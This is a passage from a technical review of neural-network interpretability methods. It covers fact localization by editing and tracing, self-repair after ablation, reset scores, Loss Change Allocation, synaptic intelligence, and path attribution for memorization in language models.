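ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when the results varied more. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Locating facts by zeroing activations, which is closer to a reset, led to the same conclusion.

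Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override information that the model normally accumulates in others. A successful edit at a high-scoring layer therefore doesn't confirm that the fact was stored there.

Wang and Veitch (2025) give an even clearer example in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* An existing method selects the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. It then shifts those activations to make the model more truthful. This simple shift worked far better on the selected heads than on random sets of 16.

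When Wang and Veitch optimised the edit separately for each set, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both sets did nearly as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer. Of 24 random heads they tried one at a time, five were just as effective. The selected heads had looked special only because the original edit suited them better. A random control can mislead in this way whenever the intervention works better on the chosen group, as with the unscaled random subsets in the CLIP experiments.

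Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, are more optimistic. They agree that tracing effects on a model's output is a poor guide to editing, and found that edits guided this way often worked no better than updating the whole model. But they also looked for the layers where information about a subject, such as the sport an athlete plays, first appears in the model's internal representation.

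The edits were more robust when they were confined to these layers. The old answers were harder to recover with multiple-choice questions, and retraining the model on half of the edited facts brought back less of the other half. The comparison included edits to random sets of the same number of parameters. The location of an edit may therefore have little effect on whether an answer changes, but more on whether the change lasts.

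### Models with a known location

These disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores a given fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one localisation method against another is circular, because agreement between them doesn't show that either is right.

They therefore built models in which they chose the location themselves. They divided the personal details of fictional people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. During training, text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them.

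Boglioni and colleagues then tested methods for making a model forget some of these people. The strongest published method, SimNPO, suppressed email addresses almost as well as an oracle given the locations of the weights to change. But the size and direction of SimNPO's changes hardly distinguished those weights from the others. The AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.515 for SimNPO and 0.915 for the oracle.

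The difference mattered when the models were fine-tuned further on other people's details. The oracle's model then revealed the fewest forgotten email addresses, though SimNPO did equally well on phone and licence numbers. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also question whether confining changes to selected parameters indicates effective forgetting.

Models like these would allow a direct test of reset scores. Resetting the weights assigned to one group should erase the details of the people in that group and leave the other groups' details mostly intact. The reset would also remove what those weights had learned from ordinary text, so its effects wouldn't be limited to that group's details.

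### Compensation by later layers

A claim about where a function is located can also be wrong because an important component has a low score. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured how much each attention layer of a seven-billion-parameter model directly raised the score of the most likely next token, then replaced the layer's output with its output for other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the reduction, so removing a direct contribution of 1 would lower the token's final score by only about 0.3.

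Part of the compensation came from later attention layers that contributed more, and the rest came from MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's score and now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that contributes to the output in the intact model is responsible for it, or whether the layers that compensate when that layer is missing are.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that when a single attention head was removed, the rest of the model compensated. This happened in several families of models, but the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original loss. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to the final normalisation, which divides the signal by its overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink the signal, so the normalisation scales up everything that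 remains, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a well-known case in which GPT-2 small should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the right name, but removing them lowers its lead over the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, a positive interaction like those in joint resets.

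Gong and colleagues looked for such backups by measuring the effect of removing each of the other heads, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads already removed. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

As a control, they chose the 16 of 5,000 random three-head sets that best matched the main heads in damage to the task, total change in the output and depth in the network. Removing these sets instead of the main heads gave an AUC of about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular and not to damage in general.

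Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent compensation happens without a backup component switching on. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to an answer's score, and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 2. Deleting the first neuron removes both the 4 and the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2, which makes it look as if another component had replaced half the loss.

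A single deletion can't distinguish this from a true backup, so Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied the strength of the first signal in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later components they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, as components that always oppose or reinforce it would. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it.

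These studies changed activations, so their percentages don't apply directly to resets. But later layers also receive different inputs after a reset, and the score measures the harm after they respond. To estimate how much they compensate, an experimenter can record their outputs in the trained network and hold them at those values after the reset. The difference in harm between this reset and an ordinary one shows how much the later layers' responses reduced or increased the harm.

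### What to report with a claim about location

For some purposes, such as choosing which layers to protect during fine-tuning, it may be enough to know that the trained network needs an update. A claim that S performs B requires more evidence, and a report should include:

- **The exact intervention.** This means the parameters in S, the checkpoint that supplied their initial values, the treatment of any normalisation statistics, the data and the metric. If the experimenter searched for S, the data for the search should be separate from the data for the final score.
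- **Scores for other behaviours.** At least one should be about as easy to disrupt as B. A second group of parameters with the opposite pattern of damage is better still.
- **Matched controls.** The control should take the same number of parameters from each layer. For a reset, it should also match the size of the updates. Another control should do as much general damage as resetting S, to check whether B suffers more than that damage would predict.
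- **A test of the output format.** The experimenter can rescale the reset weights to their trained norm, or retrain S on data that contains no information about B. The report should give performance throughout the retraining, since a temporary recovery is also informative.
- **Results for other places.** Scores for all comparable groups show whether S stands out. Joint resets and retention can reveal backups that single resets miss.
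- **Variation between training runs.** Testing one network on more examples makes its score more precise, but only further training runs can show whether the same group matters each time.

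## Comparison with dividing the loss change along the training path

A reset score depends only on a network's initial and trained values, not on the path between them. Path attribution follows the parameters throughout training and divides the change in loss at each step among them, according to how far each parameter moved and how steeply the loss sloped in that direction. The standard version is Loss Change Allocation (LCA), which Lan, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019.

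### How Loss Change Allocation works

Training moves the parameters along a path from their initial values θ⁰ to their trained values θ*. Adding up slope times movement along this path gives the total change in loss:

L(θ*) − L(θ⁰) = ∫ g(θ) · dθ

Here g is the gradient. The dot product is a sum over parameters, so the integral splits in the same way:

share of parameter i = ∫ gᵢ(θ) dθᵢ

The shares add up to the total because they are the terms of that sum. A parameter's share is negative if its movements lowered the loss on balance and positive if they raised it.

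Real training moves in separate steps, so the integral becomes a sum. At step t, the share of parameter i is roughly

gᵢ(θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁,ᵢ − θₜ,ᵢ)

The gradient in this formula is computed on the whole training set, although the optimiser's step is based on only a small batch of examples. A parameter that doesn't move gets a share of zero, and so does one that moves where the loss is flat. Adding a parameter's shares over all steps gives its total, and adding these totals over a layer gives the total for the layer.

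The formula uses the slope at the start of the step, which can be badly wrong by the end. Suppose the loss is θ² and a step takes θ from 1 to 0. The slope at the start is 2, so the formula gives a change of −2, but the loss fell by only 1. Lan and colleagues correct this with Simpson's rule, which replaces the starting slope with a weighted average:

(slope at start + 4 · slope at midpoint + slope at end) / 6

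In the example this is (2 + 4 · 1 + 0) / 6 = 1, which gives the right answer. If the error for a step is still too large, they split the step in half and apply the rule to each half.

Without the correction, the shares for a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) add up to about 13 times the real fall in loss. Across the nine combinations of network and optimiser that Lan and colleagues tested, the uncorrected version overstated the fall by 75% to 4,250%. The corrected version was never off by more than 0.3%.

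Dividing the loss change along the training path takes a lot of computation. Each step needs at least two new gradients over the full training set, one at the midpoint and one at the end. For the 20-layer ResNet, which has only 273,066 parameters, each step took 18 to 20 seconds on one graphics processor, or more than a day for 5,000 steps. Computing reset scores for all 20 layers takes 21 evaluations and no gradients.

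### How the shares depend on the path

Every path between the same two points gives the same total loss change, because the loss at each end is fixed. Each parameter's share of that total is independent of the path only if the parameters don't interact. In that case, the slope for one parameter never depends on the others, and its share is its reset score with the sign reversed. Otherwise, its share depends on where the other parameters are when it moves.

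In the backup model min(1, a + b) and the teamwork model a · b, training moves both parameters from 0 to 1 and lowers the loss from 1 to 0. These models are small enough to check by hand. The table gives the change in loss at each move along one possible path.

| Move | Change in loss, min(1, a + b) | Change in loss, a · b |
|---|---|---|
| a from 0 to 1 | −1 | 0 |
| b from 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a back to 0 | 0 | +1 |
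| b back to 0 | +1 | 0 |
| a to 1 again | −1 | 0 |
| b to 1 again | 0 | −1 |
| **Total for a** | **−2** | **+1** |
| **Total for b** | **+1** | **−2** |

The first two moves already reach the trained values. If training stopped there, a would get all the credit in the backup model and b would get all of it in the teamwork model. Moving b first would reverse both results.

The other four moves form a loop, which changes the shares but not the finished model or its reset scores. With the loop, b in the backup model and a in the teamwork model each have a share of +1, as if they had done harm. Resetting b would change nothing, while resetting a would undo everything the model learned, so the effect of resetting a parameter can't be predicted from the sign of its share.

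### Parameters and layers that raise the loss

Loops matter in practice because real training doesn't move parameters straight to their final values. Lan and colleagues tested a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on MNIST, and two larger convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. At a typical step, only 50% to 58% of the parameters that had any effect on the loss moved in a direction that lowered it. On CIFAR-10, about 50% to 51% did.

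No parameter consistently lowers or raises the loss. Zhou, Liu and Lan (2019) report in *Introducing LCA* that the most reliable parameters in the ResNet lowered the loss at 53% of steps and the least reliable at 48%. The weights changed direction about every seven steps, and many seemed to swing back and forth across a low point in the loss. Small batches explain only part of this, since even with batches of 5,000 pictures, a tenth of the training data, only 56% of the ResNet's parameters lowered the loss at a typical step.

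In both MNIST networks, every layer had a negative total, as one would expect since most of these movements cancel out within a layer. In the ResNet trained with SGD, however, the first and last layers consistently raised the loss over training as a whole across ten runs.

Lan and colleagues then froze each of these two layers at its random initial values and trained the rest of the network. Freezing the first layer didn't improve the result, because the neighbouring layers lowered the loss less than before. Freezing the last layer improved the result on both training and test data. The neighbouring layers again lowered the loss less, but the benefit of freezing the last layer outweighed this.

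The proposed explanation is that the last layer reacts too late. The optimiser uses momentum, so each update is a running average of past gradients, which at the usual setting of 0.9 are nine steps old on average. If all layers are oscillating and one lags slightly behind, the others may have flattened the slope by the time it moves back down, so its movements raise the loss more than they lower it. The backup model shows the same effect, since b always moves after a and ends up with the positive share of the loss change.

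To test this, they lowered the momentum of the last layer alone, so that it reacted to fresher gradients. Its total fell from positive to strongly negative, almost in proportion to the reduction in delay. The totals of neighbouring layers rose, and some eventually became positive. This is good evidence for the explanation. It also means that a layer's share depends partly on how quickly it reacts to gradients compared with other layers, which has little to do with what it computes in the finished network.

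A positive share is not a reliable reason to freeze a layer. In AllCNN, the other CIFAR-10 network, the last layer also raised the loss under SGD, but freezing it made the final loss worse. When AllCNN was trained with the Adam optimiser instead, none of its layers had a positive total.

Shares can also show when learning happens, which a reset score can't. In the fully connected MNIST network, Lan and colleagues marked the 20 steps at which each layer lowered the loss most for each digit. All three layers peaked at the same step 9.4 times on average, compared with 0.4 times when the researchers randomly shifted the layers' records by a step or two.

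### The last layer as a test case

The last layer of a ResNet is a useful place to compare methods, because the results look contradictory at first:

| Test of the last layer | Result | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Path attribution | It raised the loss during training | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 |
| Freezing it at its initial values | The network ends up better | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 |
| Reset | Little harm | ResNets without batch normalisation |
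| Re-randomisation | Serious harm | ResNets without batch normalisation |
| Re-randomisation | Serious harm in every model | Fifty ResNet-50 models on ImageNet |

The third and fourth rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the fifth from Gavrikov and colleagues.

The choice of replacement value can explain most of the disagreement. Lan and colleagues froze the last layer of one network at its initial values, so that layer's share of the loss change and its reset score are both exactly zero. But the layers below it adapted to its particular random weights, so replacing those weights with a new random draw would ruin the network's accuracy.

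This doesn't settle what happens when the last layer trains normally. Its positive share in ResNet-20 could go with a small reset score, like b's in the backup model, or a large one, like a's in the teamwork model. Lan and colleagues didn't reset the layer, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compute its share.

The networks also differ, since those of Gavrikov and colleagues use batch normalisation and a variety of training recipes. For the six self-supervised models in their collection, the replacement value may not be the explanation. Self-supervised training produces the features before the classification layer is trained on them. The features therefore did not adapt to the classification layer's initial values, so resetting that layer to those values would probably do as much damage as using fresh random numbers.

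The output layer isn't always robust, even in networks trained normally from the start, as the MNIST networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues show. The clearest test would be to save the initial values of one ResNet, record its shares of the loss change during training, and then try both resetting its last layer to those values and re-randomising it.

### Synaptic intelligence

Researchers had used a cheaper version of path attribution two years before LCA, for a practical purpose. A network that learns one task after another tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, protect the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. While the network learns a task, each weight keeps a running total ω of how much its movements lowered the loss. Its importance is then

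Ω = ω / (Δ² + ξ)

where Δ is how far the weight moved during the task and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the next task begins, the loss gets an extra penalty of c · Ω · (distance from the old value)² for each weight, where c sets the overall strength.

For example, a weight that moved by 0.5 and lowered the loss by 0.1 has an importance of 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4, ignoring ξ. With c = 1, moving it back to its starting value adds a penalty of 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.1, the same amount by which it lowered the loss. Synaptic intelligence thus assumes that a weight's share equals its reset score. The assumption is correct without interactions, but in the toy models above it can be wrong by the entire gain from training.

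The method adds very little computation, because it uses gradients that training already computes. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) reports that the extra storage is two numbers per weight. But those gradients come from the same small batch that determined the update, which makes the estimated totals too large. With a learning rate of 1, a true slope of 1 and batch noise with a standard deviation of 3, the real contribution averages 1 per step, while the estimate averages 1 + 3² = 10.

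*Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) found that this error is why the method works. Using a second, independent batch for the gradient removes the bias, and subtracting the unbiased estimate from the original leaves only the bias. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks for each version.

| Version of the importance score | MNIST with shuffled pixels (%) | CIFAR tasks (%) |
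|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| Unbiased | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| Bias only | 97.2 | 75.1 |

The bias-only score multiplies each weight's movement by only noise, so it should be useless for measuring which weights lowered the loss. Benzing shows that it instead approximates the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions react to small changes in each weight. Larger batches contain less noise, so they should weaken synaptic intelligence. With batches of 2,048, its accuracy on the CIFAR tasks fell to 70.0%, compared with 74.4% for a variant that Benzing designed to measure the Fisher information directly. In practice, synaptic intelligence therefore measures how sensitive the trained network is to each weight more than how much each weight lowered the loss during training.

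It is still used for language models. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included it among the methods they combined to help a model remember 100 small sets of questions and answers learned in sequence. No single method preserved more than 8.1% accuracy, while the best combination reached 34.9%. Most of the improvement came from rehearsing examples the model had generated and from merging each task's LoRA update into the main weights. Protecting important weights contributed less.

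### Integrated gradients and parameter saliency

Researchers originally developed integrated gradients to explain which parts of an input, such as the pixels of a picture, led to a prediction. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the real one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two. Applied to parameters, with the initial values as the reference, it gives

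share of parameter i = updateᵢ · average of gᵢ along the straight line from θ⁰ to θ*

These shares also add up to the total change in loss. Computing them takes only the two end points and perhaps a hundred gradients, instead of thousands. But the line passes through networks that training may never have produced, so the shares don't describe how the loss changed during training. In both toy models, a and b each get half the credit, regardless of the order in which they moved.

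Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, adapted the idea differently, averaging the gradient over a sample of inputs and over random points in a ball around the trained values, without multiplying it by the update. The resulting scores describe the network at and around its trained values, and they don't add up to the change in loss. Setting the highest-scoring parameters of two ResNets to zero did more damage than zeroing random ones. With scores computed for one CIFAR-10 class, they could destroy recognition of that class while keeping an overall F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of about 0.60. But some of their measures depend heavily on the ball's radius. One picked out important neurons when the radius was large and unimportant ones when it was small.

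*Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Shu and colleagues, 2022) uses a still simpler measure, parameter saliency. The method averages the size of the loss gradient on a single held-out picture over each convolutional filter, then compares the result with the filter's usual value on other pictures. A high score means a small change to the filter would strongly affect the loss on this picture. In a ResNet-50, switching off the 100 most salient filters for a misclassified ImageNet picture reduced confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. Switching off about 30 salient filters corrected 12% of the mistakes.

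Saliency identifies filters that need adjusting, but it does not measure what training accomplished. Every slope is zero at a minimum of the loss, so a well-trained network's saliency on the training data is close to zero everywhere, even for layers whose reset would ruin the network's performance.

| Measure | What it describes | Adds up to the total change in loss? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
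| Reset score | The trained network with one group at its initial values | Not in general | One evaluation per group |
| Loss Change Allocation | The history of training | Yes, after correction | At least two full gradients per training step |
| Synaptic intelligence | In theory the history, in practice mostly sensitivity | No, usually too large | Almost none beyond training |
| Integrated gradients on a straight line | The two end points and the line between them | Yes | About a hundred full gradients |
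| Gradients averaged over a ball | The trained network and its surroundings | No | Gradients for every sampled input and point |
| Parameter saliency | The trained network on one example | No | One gradient per example, plus a validation set for comparison |

### Path attribution in language models

Full gradients at every step are out of reach for large language models, so recent versions approximate the path or examine less of it.

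*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) divides the change in loss on each example among directions in parameter space, each of which can involve many weights. It uses directions in which the loss has high curvature at saved checkpoints, and adds a second-order term to account for that curvature. For a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed which digit of the answer the model was learning. Grouping them by the shares of the loss change assigned to these directions also revealed when it learned to carry. The shares depend on the choice of directions as well as the path, and a small set of directions covers only part of the total change.

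*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du et al., 2025) goes further and divides a model's output among parameters, training steps and individual training examples, with an exact formula for AdamW. Numerical accuracy is again a problem. For a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic, evaluating the gradient at 10 points per step reproduced only 75% of the model's answers, while 100 points reproduced all of them. Storing a score for every combination of step, parameter, example and output would take too much memory, so in practice one sums the scores over most of these. On saved checkpoints of the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM, the method indicated that MLPs in the outer layers dominated early learning and that attention in the middle layers became relatively more important later.

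The most direct comparison between shares and an intervention is in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* by Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026). They studied passages that Pythia models had memorised, meaning that a model given 32 tokens would produce the next 32 exactly. At various checkpoints, they computed how much a training update on each passage would lower the loss on that passage, and divided that reduction among the parameters. Because the developers of Pythia didn't save the optimiser's internal state, these shares describe simulated updates without momentum and don't add up to the real change over training.

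The input embeddings received a large part of the credit, mainly because they move the most. But when Eichin and colleagues set the highest-scoring parameters, most of them embeddings, to zero, the loss on other text rose as fast as the memorised passages disappeared. They conclude that the embeddings' large shares are a by-product of training and that embeddings don't cause memorisation. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because zeroing an embedding removes all the model's information about a token. The loss on other text would probably rise even if the embeddings also stored something about the passages.

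Excluding the embeddings made the shares a much better guide. In Pythia-1B, zeroing the top 0.02% of parameters, ranked by shares from as early as step 2,000, removed nearly all the memorised passages from the final model. With shares from later checkpoints, a tenth as many parameters were enough, and the loss on comparison texts rose by less than 0.1. Pythia's initial values are public, so one could reset the same parameters instead of zeroing them. This would remove only the changes made by training and be a fairer test of the embeddings.

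The shares also showed how memorisation changed during training, which neither zeroing parameters nor resetting them in the finished model could show. Updates from other text kept pushing up the loss on passages that appear many times in the training data, partly overwriting them, especially in the lowest layers. This affected passages that the models memorised after five or fewer appearances much less, which may explain why they didn't need repeating.
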